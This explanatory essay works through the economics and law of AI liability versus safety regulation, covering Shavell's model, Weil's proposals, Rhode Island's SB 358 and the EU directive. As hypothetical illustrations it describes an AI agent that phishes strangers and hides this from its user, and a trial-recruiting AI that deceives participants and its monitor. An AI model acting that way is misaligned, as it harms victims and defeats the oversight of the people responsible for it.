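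Some firms lack knowledge because they have no motive to acquire it. Suppose a test costs $50,000 and has a 10% chance of revealing a flaw that would cost $20 million to fix. If the flaw would hurt only strangers, and the firm would have to fix it once it knew, running the test would cost the firm just over $2 million on average. A firm that cares only about profit won't run it, and can then say truthfully that it knows of no problem. A larger research budget wouldn't change this, so someone else would have to run the test or make the firm run it.

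## Calculate when liability works better than a fixed rule

A firm that would rather not run a safety test may run it if victims can sue after an accident, or if a regulator forbids the firm to operate until it has done so. The threat of a lawsuit is weak if victims might not sue or the firm couldn't pay. A rule that treats all firms alike is crude if they differ. Shavell's 1984 model measures both faults in dollars, so we can estimate how bad one has to be before the other method works better.

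### The model

Each firm spends *x* on care. It then has an accident with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as care rises, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident does harm *h*. Society wants the smallest total of care and expected harm:

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

The total is smallest when one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. Beyond that point, each extra dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

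Firms differ in how much harm, *h*, they could do. One deployer might use a language model to recommend films, while another uses the same model to suggest drug doses. Each firm knows its own *h*, but the regulator knows only how *h* varies across the industry.

Suppose first that liability is strict and there is no regulation. Victims sue with probability *q*, and a firm with assets *y* can't pay more than *y*. The firm therefore minimises

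*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the two amounts. If a firm has $60,000, could do $100,000 of harm and has an even chance of escaping a suit, it expects an accident to cost it $30,000. It then takes the care that would be right for a $30,000 accident.

A regulator can instead set a standard *s*, the amount of care every firm must take before it may operate. Since the regulator can't tell the firms apart, it chooses the *s* that minimises *s* + *p*(*s*) × (average harm).

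Under liability, firms that could do more harm generally take more care, which a single standard can't achieve. But a firm takes too little care unless victims always sue and it can pay in full. Once the possible harm exceeds its assets, it ignores any further increase. Under regulation, the best standard is the level of care that suits a firm that could do an average amount of harm, so safer firms take too much care and more dangerous firms take too little.

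The standard therefore does better if the threat of damages is weak enough, or if firms are similar enough for one rule to suit them all. Otherwise liability does better. Shavell finds that using both usually works better than using either alone. The exceptions are when the threat of damages is too weak to add anything to the standard, and when victims always sue and firms can always pay, which makes a standard unnecessary. When both are useful, the standard should be lower than it would be without liability.

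### Shavell's numbers

In Shavell's example, a firm that spends *x* dollars on care has an accident with probability *p*(*x*) = e^(−0.1*x*), so every extra $10 of care divides that probability by about 2.7. The harm a firm could do is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000.

One more dollar of care then prevents 0.1 × e^(−0.1*x*) × *h* of expected harm. Setting this equal to one dollar gives the ideal care:

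*x** = 10 ln(0.1*h*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The chance of an accident at that level is 10/*h*. A firm that could do $100,000 of harm should spend $92.10 and run a risk of 1 in 10,000, which leaves $10 of expected harm. The average firm could do $55,000 of harm, so the best uniform standard is $86.12.

For liability, Shavell tries three combinations of assets and chance of suit. We can call them a strong threat ($80,000 and 90%), a middling threat ($70,000 and 65%) and a weak threat ($60,000 and 50%). The most dangerous firm, with *h* at $100,000, would respond as follows:

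| | Care | Chance of an accident | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $92.10 | 1 in 10,000 | $102.10 |
| Uniform standard | $86.12 | 1 in 5,500 | $104.31 |
| Strong threat of damages | $88.82 | 1 in 7,200 | $102.71 |
| Middling threat | $84.23 | 1 in 4,550 | $106.21 |
| Weak threat | $80.06 | 1 in 3,000 | $113.40 |

The weak threat raises this firm's total cost about 11% above the ideal, but makes its accidents more than three times as likely. The cost rises less than the risk because the firm saves $12 on care.

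The standard does worst with the safest firms. A firm that could do only $10,000 of harm should spend $69.08. Under the standard, it spends $17 more to prevent about $8 of expected harm, so its total cost rises from $79.08 to $87.94. Even the weak threat of damages does better here, with a total cost of $82.15.

To compare the methods for the whole industry, we average the cost over all firms. With ideal care, the average would be $94.62.

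| Threat of damages | Liability alone | Standard alone | Both together | Best standard when using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | $94.73 | $96.13 | $94.73 | $70 |
| Middling | $96.17 | $96.13 | $96.04 | $76 |
| Weak | $99.44 | $96.13 | $96.13 | $86.12 |

Shavell reports that liability beats the standard under both the strong and middling threats. But his formula puts the standard ahead by about five cents under the middling threat, so it seems fairer to call that case a tie. His results for the strong and weak threats match the formula.

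The joint standards look odd because they are set only for firms that would spend less under liability alone. Under the middling threat, liability alone makes any firm that could do more than about $31,000 of harm spend over $76 on care. The $76 standard therefore affects only firms below that level. They could do about $20,000 of harm on average, and $76 is the ideal spending on care for that amount. Under the strong threat, the standard affects only firms that could do less than about $13,000 of harm. Adding it saves about a tenth of a cent per firm, less than it would cost to enforce.

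Counting accidents would be a poor way to judge these policies. The average firm has a 1 in 3,900 chance of an accident with ideal care and a 1 in 5,500 chance under the uniform standard. The standard prevents more accidents because it forces the safest firms to avoid small ones at great expense, but it also lets the most dangerous firms have too many large ones.

### Which weakness to repair

The threat of liability is weak because the chance of suit and firms' assets are both low, and in this example the low chance of suit matters more. If firms had enough assets to pay for any accident but victims still sued only half the time, the average cost of liability would fall from $99.44 to $97.68, which is still higher than the cost of the standard. If assets stayed at $60,000 but victims sued 90% of the time, it would fall to $95.10, which is lower than the cost of the standard.

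For harms of this size, a legislature that wants liability to work should probably start by making it easier to sue. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes reforms that would move part of the burden of proof to developers and deployers, for example by presuming that an AI system was defective unless its maker shows otherwise. In Shavell's terms, this presumption raises *q* because more victims can expect to win and so have a reason to sue, but it doesn't increase a firm's ability to pay.

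### The judgment-proof problem

In Shavell's example, a firm's accident probability is 10 divided by what it expects to pay. A firm that expects to pay for the full harm runs the ideal risk, and one that expects to pay for a tenth of it runs ten times that risk. The result is the same whether the shortfall comes from low assets or from victims who don't sue.

We can apply this to the earlier developer, which has $10 billion in assets and a system that might do $1 trillion of damage. Suppose that victims are certain to sue and that every $100 million spent on care divides the chance of catastrophe by about 2.7, which is Shavell's curve on a larger scale.

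| | Care | Chance of catastrophe | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $921 million | 1 in 10,000 | $1.02 billion |
| Liability alone | $461 million | 1 in 100 | $10.46 billion |
| Standard set for $100 billion of harm | $691 million | 1 in 1,000 | $1.69 billion |

The developer saves about $460 million on care and adds $9.9 billion of expected harm. In the last row, the regulator underestimates the damage by a factor of ten. Its standard is much too low, but the total cost is still less than a sixth of the total under liability. When a firm can pay for only a hundredth of the harm, a regulator can be badly wrong about the size of the danger and still do better than liability, as long as it knows a safety measure that works.

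These figures assume that a catastrophe is certain if the developer takes no care, which is far too pessimistic. But liability would still lead to too little care if the starting risk were lower. If the chance of catastrophe with no care were 1%, the ideal spending would be $461 million, but the developer would spend nothing, because its first dollar of care would save it only one dollar in expected damages and each later dollar would save it less.

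The exact multiple depends on the shape of the curve. If care reduced risk more slowly, with *p*(*x*) equal to 1/(1 + *x*), a firm that expected to pay a tenth of the harm would run about three times the ideal risk, and one that expected to pay a hundredth would run ten times. Nobody has measured this curve for a frontier model, so the hundredfold figure is only an illustration. It is much safer to conclude that a firm runs more than the ideal risk when it expects to pay less than the full harm, since this holds for any curve on which extra care keeps reducing the risk.

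Shavell's 1986 paper on the judgment-proof problem adds that such firms take on too many dangerous activities. In his example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. Similarly, our developer expects to pay about $561 million for care and damages, so it will release any model that it expects to earn more than that, even though the total expected cost is $10.46 billion.

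The problem is milder under negligence, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. With the curve from Shavell's example, a firm takes proper care under negligence as long as it expects to pay at least 37% of the harm if found careless. Under strict liability, a firm that expected to pay 37% would run 2.7 times the ideal risk. But negligence doesn't help with the trillion-dollar catastrophe, because the firm would expect to pay only a hundredth of the harm.

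A judgment-proof firm also has less reason to buy insurance. If a firm with $30,000 in assets insures itself against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium covers losses it would never have had to pay. A legislature can make insurance compulsory, but *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that this weakens the firm's incentive to take care if the insurer can't see how careful the firm is.

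Firms can be judgment-proof even when the harm they cause isn't catastrophic. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds this problem among companies that sell legal advice from AI systems, many of them young and short of money. These companies also often limit their liability by contract, so victims may have trouble winning damages at all. A small company that gives the same bad advice to thousands of people could owe far more than it has, even though no single mistake would ruin a larger firm.

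A rich firm can take as little care as a poor one if it expects a government bailout or subsidy to limit its losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls this charity hazard. If our developer expected the government to rescue it after $5 billion of losses, it would take only as much care as a firm with $5 billion, and its risk would double again.

Pommey (2026) studies firms whose members can't pay the penalties a regulator imposes on them. For these firms, the threat of a large fine after an accident has the same limit as the threat of damages. Shavell's standard avoids this problem because a firm must comply before it may operate. A regulator that can only fine a developer after a disaster loses most of this advantage.

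### When to use both

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that Shavell's finding that liability and regulation work well together depends on courts consistently failing to raise damages to account for victims who don't sue. If victims sue only 65% of the time, a court could divide the harm by 0.65 and award that larger sum, a form of punitive damages. Firms would then pay for the full harm on average, up to the limit of their assets.

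Schmitz proves that combining the tools never helps when damages are corrected in this way and all firms have equal assets. Firms that can pay already take the right amount of care, so adding a standard can only make some of them take too much. If too many firms can't pay, the standard alone is better. In Shavell's middling case, corrected damages alone would lower the average cost to $95.56, compared with $96.04 for the combination Shavell recommends.

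But Schmitz also finds that both tools can be worth using when some firms are rich and others poor, which describes the AI industry well. Suppose that half the firms in Shavell's example have $20,000 and half have $100,000, and that victims always sue:

- Liability alone costs $99.03 on average. The rich firms take ideal care but the poor ones take far too little.
- The $86.12 standard alone costs $96.13.
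- With both, the best standard is about $84.60 and the average cost is $95.84.

The standard controls the poor firms, while liability makes the more dangerous rich firms do more than the standard requires. The standard can be slightly lower than before because liability now also controls the rich firms.

In principle, a regulator could do better still by applying the standard only to poor firms and relying on liability for rich ones. Schmitz notes that this might violate equal treatment under the law. It also conflicts with the common political instinct to spare small companies from regulation. If a start-up's model could do as much harm as a large developer's, exempting start-ups would remove the standard from the firms that need it most.

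A tax could also cover harm for which nobody would sue. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, concludes that a tax should cover only that harm and that liability should be used as far as possible. To set the tax, though, the state has to estimate the expected harm in advance, while a court deciding liability can assess the harm after it happens.

Everyone so far has assumed that a firm which meets the standard can still be sued. Shavell points out that this is the general legal principle, and it fits his result that a joint standard should be a minimum. Schwartzstein and Shleifer disagree when an innovation is worth more to society than to the firm that makes it, because the risk of litigation can discourage the firm from making it. They argue that meeting a safety standard should then reduce the firm's liability or sometimes remove it.

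This argument seems more persuasive for a medical chatbot than for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Patients may gain much more from the chatbot than its developer can charge them, and a regulator can compare its answers with those of doctors. For the pathogen risk, removing liability would mean trusting the standard to cover every important danger. It would also remove the developer's reason to do more than the standard requires, which is the main benefit of combining liability with a standard.

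### When the regulator knows something firms don't

In the basic model, firms know more than the regulator. Shavell then supposes that each knows something the other doesn't. The harm is now the sum of two parts, *h*₁ and *h*₂. Each firm knows its own *h*₁, which depends on its circumstances. Only the regulator knows *h*₂, which is the same for every firm. For a chatbot, *h*₁ might depend on who its users are, and *h*₂ on how dangerous a certain recipe is regardless of who has it.

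In the numerical version, *h*₁ lies between $0 and $90,000, and *h*₂ is equally likely to be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. Firms therefore treat *h*₂ as $10,000 on average. With $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of suit, the best policies are:

| What the regulator knows *h*₂ to be | Best standard without liability | Best standard with liability |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $84.12 | None |
| $10,000 | $86.12 | $70 |
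| $20,000 | $87.80 | $81 |

If *h*₂ is zero, liability alone makes firms take more than enough care, because they are guarding against a danger that doesn't exist. If *h*₂ is $20,000, they take too little. For example, a firm whose *h*₁ is zero expects to pay $9,000 after an accident, so it spends $68.02 on care and runs a risk of 1 in 900. The true harm is $20,000, for which the ideal risk is 1 in 2,000. The $81 standard makes the firm slightly too careful but cuts the total cost from $90.24 to $87.07.

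In this example, the regulator's private knowledge isn't enough to make a standard alone better than liability alone, because what firms know about themselves differs by up to $90,000, while what the regulator knows is worth at most $20,000. The result could easily reverse if the regulator's knowledge were worth more. Under liability, a firm that underestimates the harm by a factor of ten behaves just like one that can pay only a tenth of it. If its victims also sue only one time in ten, it runs a hundred times the ideal risk.

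According to Shavell, a regulator can't always tell firms what it knows, because information about risk can be too complex or technical to pass on easily. For AI, it may also be secret, as it was for the nuclear classifier. Where a regulator can publish what it knows, it should probably try that before setting a high standard, because a firm that knows the true danger and expects to pay for any harm it causes can choose the care that suits its own case.

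### What the calculation leaves out

In Shavell's model, firms choose how much to spend on care, and everyone knows how much safety each dollar buys. That is reasonable for a lawnmower guard, but for many AI risks, nobody can name a measure that would reliably work at any price. A standard that requires firms to spend $691 million on care achieves nothing if they spend it on a filter that doesn't work, so the trillion-dollar example applies to deploying a known safety measure, not to finding one.

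For the same reason, the model can't represent a firm that searches for a better safety measure. A successful search would change *p*(*x*) itself, so the same spending would buy more safety.

The regulator also needs a reasonably accurate estimate of the average harm. Shavell assumes the regulator knows the exact distribution of harm. If it instead thought the average was $27,500 when it was really $55,000, it would set a standard of $79.19, and the average cost would be $99.19. That is much higher than the cost of liability under the strong threat, but still slightly lower than the cost under the weak one.

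The model also leaves out administrative costs, although Shavell roughly estimates them. He assumes the legal system spends about $200 per accident, since most disputes settle cheaply. With about three accidents for every 10,000 firms, that comes to six cents per firm. (His note gives 18 cents, apparently a multiplication error.) A regulator would be cheaper only if it spent less than that per firm, which it might manage by inspecting a few firms at random. These costs could easily determine whether liability or the standard is better in the middling case, where the two are only five cents apart.

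The calculation changes for AI because there are fewer developers and their accidents could be much larger. In the trillion-dollar example, the standard saves almost $9 billion compared with liability, so an inspectorate that cost $100 million a year would be cheap if it achieved even a small part of that saving. But a week of inspecting the shopping assistant that orders the wrong boiler could cost more than all the wrong boilers.

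Finally, each of Shavell's firms chooses its level of care without considering competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much rivalry can affect firms' choices, using a model of two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of what people can do. In the model, a catastrophe caused by the leader's system also harms the follower, so a firm expects the same damage whether it leads or follows. The expected damage therefore doesn't affect its decision about whether to go first.

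A private penalty that falls only on the leader doesn't drop out. The leader will deploy its system only once the system's value exceeds

[*I* + (1 − π)*F*] / [π(1 − 2*S*)]

where *I* is the cost of deploying, π is the chance that the system is safe, *F* is the penalty and *S* is the follower's share of the value. Suppose that deploying costs $10 billion, the system is 90% likely to be safe and the follower would get a tenth of the value. With no penalty, the leader goes ahead once the system is worth $13.9 billion, however many trillions of dollars of damage it might do. A $100 billion penalty doubles that threshold to $27.8 billion.

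The leader still has to be able to pay, so the paper suggests holding the money in escrow or raising it through catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified event occurs. The paper proposes an event that would trigger payment before a catastrophe, such as deploying an unsafe system without an independent safety certificate, because a catastrophe might leave nobody to collect. Whoever decides what the certificate requires needs most of the same knowledge as a regulator writing a standard.

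## Choose a liability rule

Shavell takes the available safety measures as given in his calculation, but the choice of liability rule also affects whether a firm looks for measures that nobody has thought of yet.

In an example from Weil, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent works out that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides what it is doing from the user. Suppose the victims trace the thefts to the agent and sue its developer.

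### What each rule makes a firm look for

Under negligence, the victims have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. For example, if other developers screen their agents' outgoing emails and this one didn't, the victims have a good case. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that courts treat a failure to follow industry practice as strong evidence of negligence. If the developer did everything its competitors do, the victims need to find some other precaution, and Weil thinks there may not be one that they can prove the developer should have taken.

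Even proof of a lapse may not be enough to make the developer liable. If the developer skipped a month of testing, the victims must also show that the testing would have prevented the thefts, for instance because the developer would have seen the problem and held the agent back.

Under strict liability, the victims only have to show that the agent caused their losses. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that the law should apply this rule to frontier AI, much as it already does to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger.

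Some invented figures show how the rules differ. Suppose that, without precautions, the agent would do $30 million of expected harm to strangers each year. The developer can take three steps. It can install a known email filter, fund research that has a one in three chance of finding a training method that prevents $12 million of harm, and stop selling a mode in which the agent works overnight unsupervised.

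| Step | Cost to the developer | Expected harm prevented | Damages saved under negligence | Damages saved under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the filter | $2 million | $12 million | $12 million | $12 million |
| Pay for the research | $3 million | $4 million | None | $4 million |
| Drop the overnight mode | $1 million in lost profit | $4 million | None | $4 million |

The developer installs only the filter under negligence, but takes all three steps under strict liability. Strict liability therefore leaves society $4 million a year better off in total. Negligence may even give the developer a reason to avoid the research, because once it has found a better training method, a court can hold it liable for not using it.

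The last row assumes that courts won't ask whether the developer should have sold the overnight mode at all. Weil argues that they usually don't ask this kind of question. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks this makes negligence look weaker than it is. Courts have accepted that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to take, and they could also find a developer negligent for releasing a model that is too dangerous. He also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead argued that they had taken reasonable precautions.

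He may well be right about flagrant cases, so negligence could sometimes cover the last row of the table. Negligence is harder to apply to the research, because a jury that can decide a model was too dangerous to release still can't easily say which experiment the developer should have run to make it safer.

Strict liability also gives firms an unwelcome incentive to look for ways to avoid being traced, since they must pay for all the harm that is traced to them. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If someone uses the published model in a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to show which model was used, whereas a developer that rents out access can keep logs. Under negligence, a court could at least count the decision to publish the weights, the riskier form of release, against the developer.

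Ramakrishnan would make negligence claims easier for victims to pursue. If a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a human did it, he would let the case go to a jury without expert evidence about the developer's precautions. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it took reasonable care. Either version would greatly help the phishing victims, who would then lose mainly when the developer could persuade a jury that it had been careful. That is the case on which he and Weil disagree.

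### Rhode Island's bills

Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358 for accidents like the phishing one. The victims would have to prove that the agent's conduct would have been a tort (a wrong someone can sue over) if a human had done it. They would also have to prove that neither the user nor any firm that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable, however careful it had been.

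Some torts require intent, and many people doubt that an AI system can intend anything. The bill therefore lets a jury presume whatever state of mind it would infer in a human who acted the same way. The developer could try to rebut the presumption.

This is narrower than the rule for dynamite, because a victim would get nothing if a careful human might have done the same thing. It's more like the rule that makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit at work.

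The bill has not become law. On 18 March 2025, a Senate committee recommended holding it for further study, and FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025) lists no later action. Four House members introduced a similar bill, Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), in February 2026. Castro (2026), in *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI, crypto*, counts a House bill for "individuals injured by artificial intelligence" among that session's failures, and this is evidently the same bill.

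Anyone who revives the 2026 bill should review its definition of a developer, which includes a firm that only fine-tunes an existing model (trains it further on extra data). A hospital that adapted a rented model could be liable however careful it was. But elsewhere the bill treats such a firm as an intermediary and applies a negligence standard.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Neither rule helps much with a catastrophe so large that nobody could collect the damages. Weil proposes that courts charge for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it, by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation.

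In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough willing participants, so it deceives or coerces people into joining. It hides this from its supervisors and from the AI system that monitors it. The drug harms 100 people, and compensating them at $100,000 each comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 would receive another $20 million.

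American courts would be unlikely to award this today. They normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are reluctant to let those damages be a large multiple of the compensation. Here the multiple would be 200. Weil therefore thinks legislation is the more promising route. He accepts that the 0.2% would be very hard to estimate, but points out that a regulator would need a similar estimate, and would need it before the system had failed. In a 2024 interview with Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he added that juries need only get the sum roughly right, as long as they don't consistently err in one direction.

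A $2 billion award is also too low if most such systems never produce a lawsuit. If only one deployment in ten leads to a near miss whose victims sue and win, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To correct this, the court would have to award $20 billion, which many developers couldn't pay.

Weil acknowledges that his scheme works badly if near misses are rare. He also told Filan that he worries about firms removing the failures that people can sue over without solving the catastrophic risk. For example, the developer of the trial system could forbid it to recruit patients. The lawsuits would stop, but the system would still be disposed to deceive its supervisors, and the next incident might be much worse.

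He proposes setting punitive damages highest where preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. That seems like the right aim, though it requires a court to predict how a fix for one failure would affect another that hasn't happened. Ramakrishnan suggests a simpler measure that would help here, which is to award extra damages against a developer that failed to look for harmful incidents or failed to disclose them. A firm would then have less to gain from hiding a warning sign.

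Weil describes other limits of liability. Developers may move to countries with weaker rules, where victims would find it hard to enforce a judgment. Governments are often immune from suits, and the threat of damages has little effect on officials anyway. Liability also doesn't fund safety research that every firm can copy, so he would support that research with prizes and subsidies.

### How much work tort law should do

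Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law as a supplement to regulation, and would choose regulation if they could have only one. Weil would rely mainly on liability and use other tools where it falls short. Several of their disagreements are about practical problems that a legislature could address.

One objection is delay. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a tort case can take years or even decades, and that most viable claims settle before a court can make new law. Weil replies that a statute could announce the rule in advance, and that firms respond to the damages they expect as well as those they have paid. But expected damages influence only firms that see the danger, and Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that the most enthusiastic developers will be those that most underestimate their own risks. Weil would require such firms to persuade an insurer to cover them before they deploy,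 which is close to regulation.

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, objects in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that judges and state officials lack the expertise to apply liability to AI, and that firms would face dozens of different state laws. Weil replies, in line with Shavell, that strict liability requires less of a court than negligence does. He adds that it does not set duties for firms that could vary from state to state.

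Weil is more convincing about expertise, at least for ordinary damages. Under SB 358, a jury would have to decide whether a human who sent those emails would be liable, which is much easier than judging how a developer trained its model. His reply about state laws is weaker. About one American in 300 lives in Rhode Island, so if the state acted alone, its law would make a developer pay for roughly 1/300 of the harm the developer causes nationwide.

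In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball worries about liability expanding. Judges and scholars built most of America's strict product liability without a vote in any legislature, and he expects a limited rule for AI to grow the same way. He would prefer that the parties divide foreseeable risks by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms. That could work well for a florist or a hospital that rents an agent. The contracts could also compensate outsiders, but the phishing victims would have had no say in the amount. Ball doubts that contracts alone could deal with catastrophic risks.

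Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability is harder to answer. Like Schwartzstein and Shleifer, he worries about products that are worth more to society than to the firm, but he applies this to a model's individual answers. Suppose that answering questions about safe doses of a common medicine is worth $10 million to users and earns the developer $1 million, but a few people misuse the answers and suffer $3 million of harm. Under strict liability for all harm, the developer would lose $2 million by answering, so it would make the model refuse. Under negligence, the developer would let the model answer, as long as the court agreed that answering was reasonable.

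Weil replies that governments can subsidise the benefits. But a general subsidy for AI wouldn't change this decision, because the developer would collect it whether or not the model answered questions about doses. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could run a subsidy precise enough to help. The objection is much weaker against SB 358, which would make the developer pay only for conduct that would be wrongful in a human, because giving an honest answer about a dose usually isn't wrongful.

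Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence for firms that couldn't pay for a catastrophe, because a careful firm would owe nothing. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that might cause $200 billion of harm, and gives the costs of three safety programmes, which we can use to work out what the developer would do. All totals are in millions of dollars and include the programme's cost.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's total under strict liability | Under negligence, if the court requires "advanced" | Under negligence, if the court requires "comprehensive" | Total for everyone |
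|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 60 | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 50 | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 200 | 200 | 400 |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. Negligence works better if the developer expects a court to accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, because it can then avoid all liability by spending $50 million. But if it expects the court to require the comprehensive programme, which is best for everyone, it chooses the basic one and accepts the risk of liability. Ramakrishnan says negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the stronger programmes, but on his own figures it could make only the advanced one worthwhile.

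So for this developer, neither rule achieves what a regulator could by requiring the comprehensive programme before release. Ramakrishnan reaches a similar conclusion. In 2024 he argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now thinks they are emerging, and that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce the risks in advance.

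### Developer, deployer or user

Several firms may have contributed to the same accident. Weil told Filan that in most American states, a victim can collect the full damages from any one liable firm, which can then recover a share from the others. In other states, the victim can collect from each firm only that firm's share. The first rule is much better for a victim when one of the firms has no money. Neither rule determines which firms should be liable.

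Suppose a company, the operator, rents an AI agent to write to potential customers. If neither the operator nor the agent's developer takes care, the agent does $100,000 of expected harm to strangers each year. The operator can pay staff $20,000 to review the agent's messages, and the developer can spend $15,000 on better training. Review alone cuts the expected harm to $50,000, training alone cuts it to $60,000, and both together cut it to $20,000. The total cost of precautions and remaining harm is lowest, at $55,000, when both take care.

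Suppose also that the operator can't tell how well the developer has trained the agent, and that the two firms don't make contracts about care.

| Who pays for the harm | Does the operator review? | Does the developer train? | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator, always | Yes | No | $70,000 |
| The developer, always | No | Yes | $75,000 |
| The operator if it was careless, otherwise the developer | Yes | Yes | $55,000 |
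| The developer if it was careless, otherwise the operator | Yes | Yes | $55,000 |

If only one party pays for harm, the other takes no precautions. Both take care if one party is liable only when it is careless and the other bears any remaining losses. The first takes care to avoid liability, and the second does so to reduce the losses it would bear.

The last two rules give the same total, but it's usually better to leave the remaining harm with the developer. The court then only has to decide whether the operator's staff read the messages, which is much easier than judging how the developer trained the agent. The developer also still expects to pay $20,000 a year, so it gains from finding a better training method. If the operator bore that cost instead, the developer would stop improving its training once it was good enough for the court.

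Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2022), in *Liability for Robots II*, call this arrangement manufacturer residual liability. They find that it comes close to producing the right amount of care, use and research, and to getting people to adopt safer robots. SB 358 is similar, because the developer pays only if the user and any intermediaries were not at fault. The rule also fits Ramakrishnan's example of a university that carelessly fine-tunes a diagnostic model, where the university should pay unless the developer had reason to expect the carelessness.

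Under this arrangement, an operator that has reviewed its messages owes nothing more, however many it sends. The developer can correct for this weakness by charging more for each use, but only if it rents out the model rather than letting anyone download it for free.

The developer must also be able to pay. If it could cover only a fifth of the remaining harm, training would save it just $6,000 in expected damages, so it wouldn't spend the $15,000 it costs. Leaving the remaining harm with a wealthy operator would then make more sense. The choice of who is liable matters less if the operator can check the developer's training, because even an operator that always paid for the harm would then pay the developer up to $30,000 to train the agent properly.

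Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, argues that liability does little to make consumers more careful, partly because of cognitive biases. He would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries that arise from the use of AI systems, whoever was at fault. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, would vary the rule with the use and the type of harm instead of applying one rule to all AI. That seems sensible, since a hospital can do much more to check an AI system's advice than a patient can.

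### The European Union's new directive

The EU has settled some of these questions in its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product whether or not it was careless, and a product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect.

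The directive spreads liability along the supply chain. The firm that sells the finished product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component, which could be the developer of the underlying model. A firm that substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer. If several firms are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and none of them can avoid liability to the victim by contract. A company that only uses an AI system doesn't count as a manufacturer, so claims against it depend on national law. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

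If victims have a plausible case, a court can also order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, a rule close to Ramakrishnan's proposal.

However, the phishing victims might get nothing. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. Someone might have a claim if the agent deleted their family photos, but would have to rely on national law if it stole their savings. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to help with claims based on fault, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

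The rule is also less strict than it sounds, because a manufacturer escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states can limit this defence. A firm therefore can't excuse itself by not reading the research, but the rule does little to make it investigate dangers beyond everyone's current knowledge, which is where Weil most wants firms to look. Knowledge that emerges while the manufacturer still controls the product also counts, so a developer that keeps updating its model has reason to follow new research.

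### When to reward compliance

Under the directive, a manufacturer can't defend itself simply by showing that it followed the safety rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that American courts normally treat compliance only as evidence of reasonable care. A compliance defence would change this, as would a liability shield, which protects a whole class of firms or claims.

Several recent proposals would offer one:

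- Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would let developers opt in to certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. In return, they would get protection from tort liability when customers misuse their models.
- California's SB 813 would have protected developers that met standards set by third parties.
- The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress in 2025, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools. PYMNTS reports that it would replace differing state standards with a single federal one. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how its model works and where it fails.
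- Rhode Island's 2026 bill would protect a developer whose model met the standard of care for humans who do the same job.

A liability shield makes the most sense when a good measure already exists and firms are slow to adopt it. The firm then knows exactly what it must do and what it gets in return, and people may benefit more from a filter that works than from the right to sue. One strength of the RISE Act's condition is that it rewards developers for publishing information that professionals need. The condition makes less sense for an agent that acts faster than a doctor can check, or that hides what it's doing.

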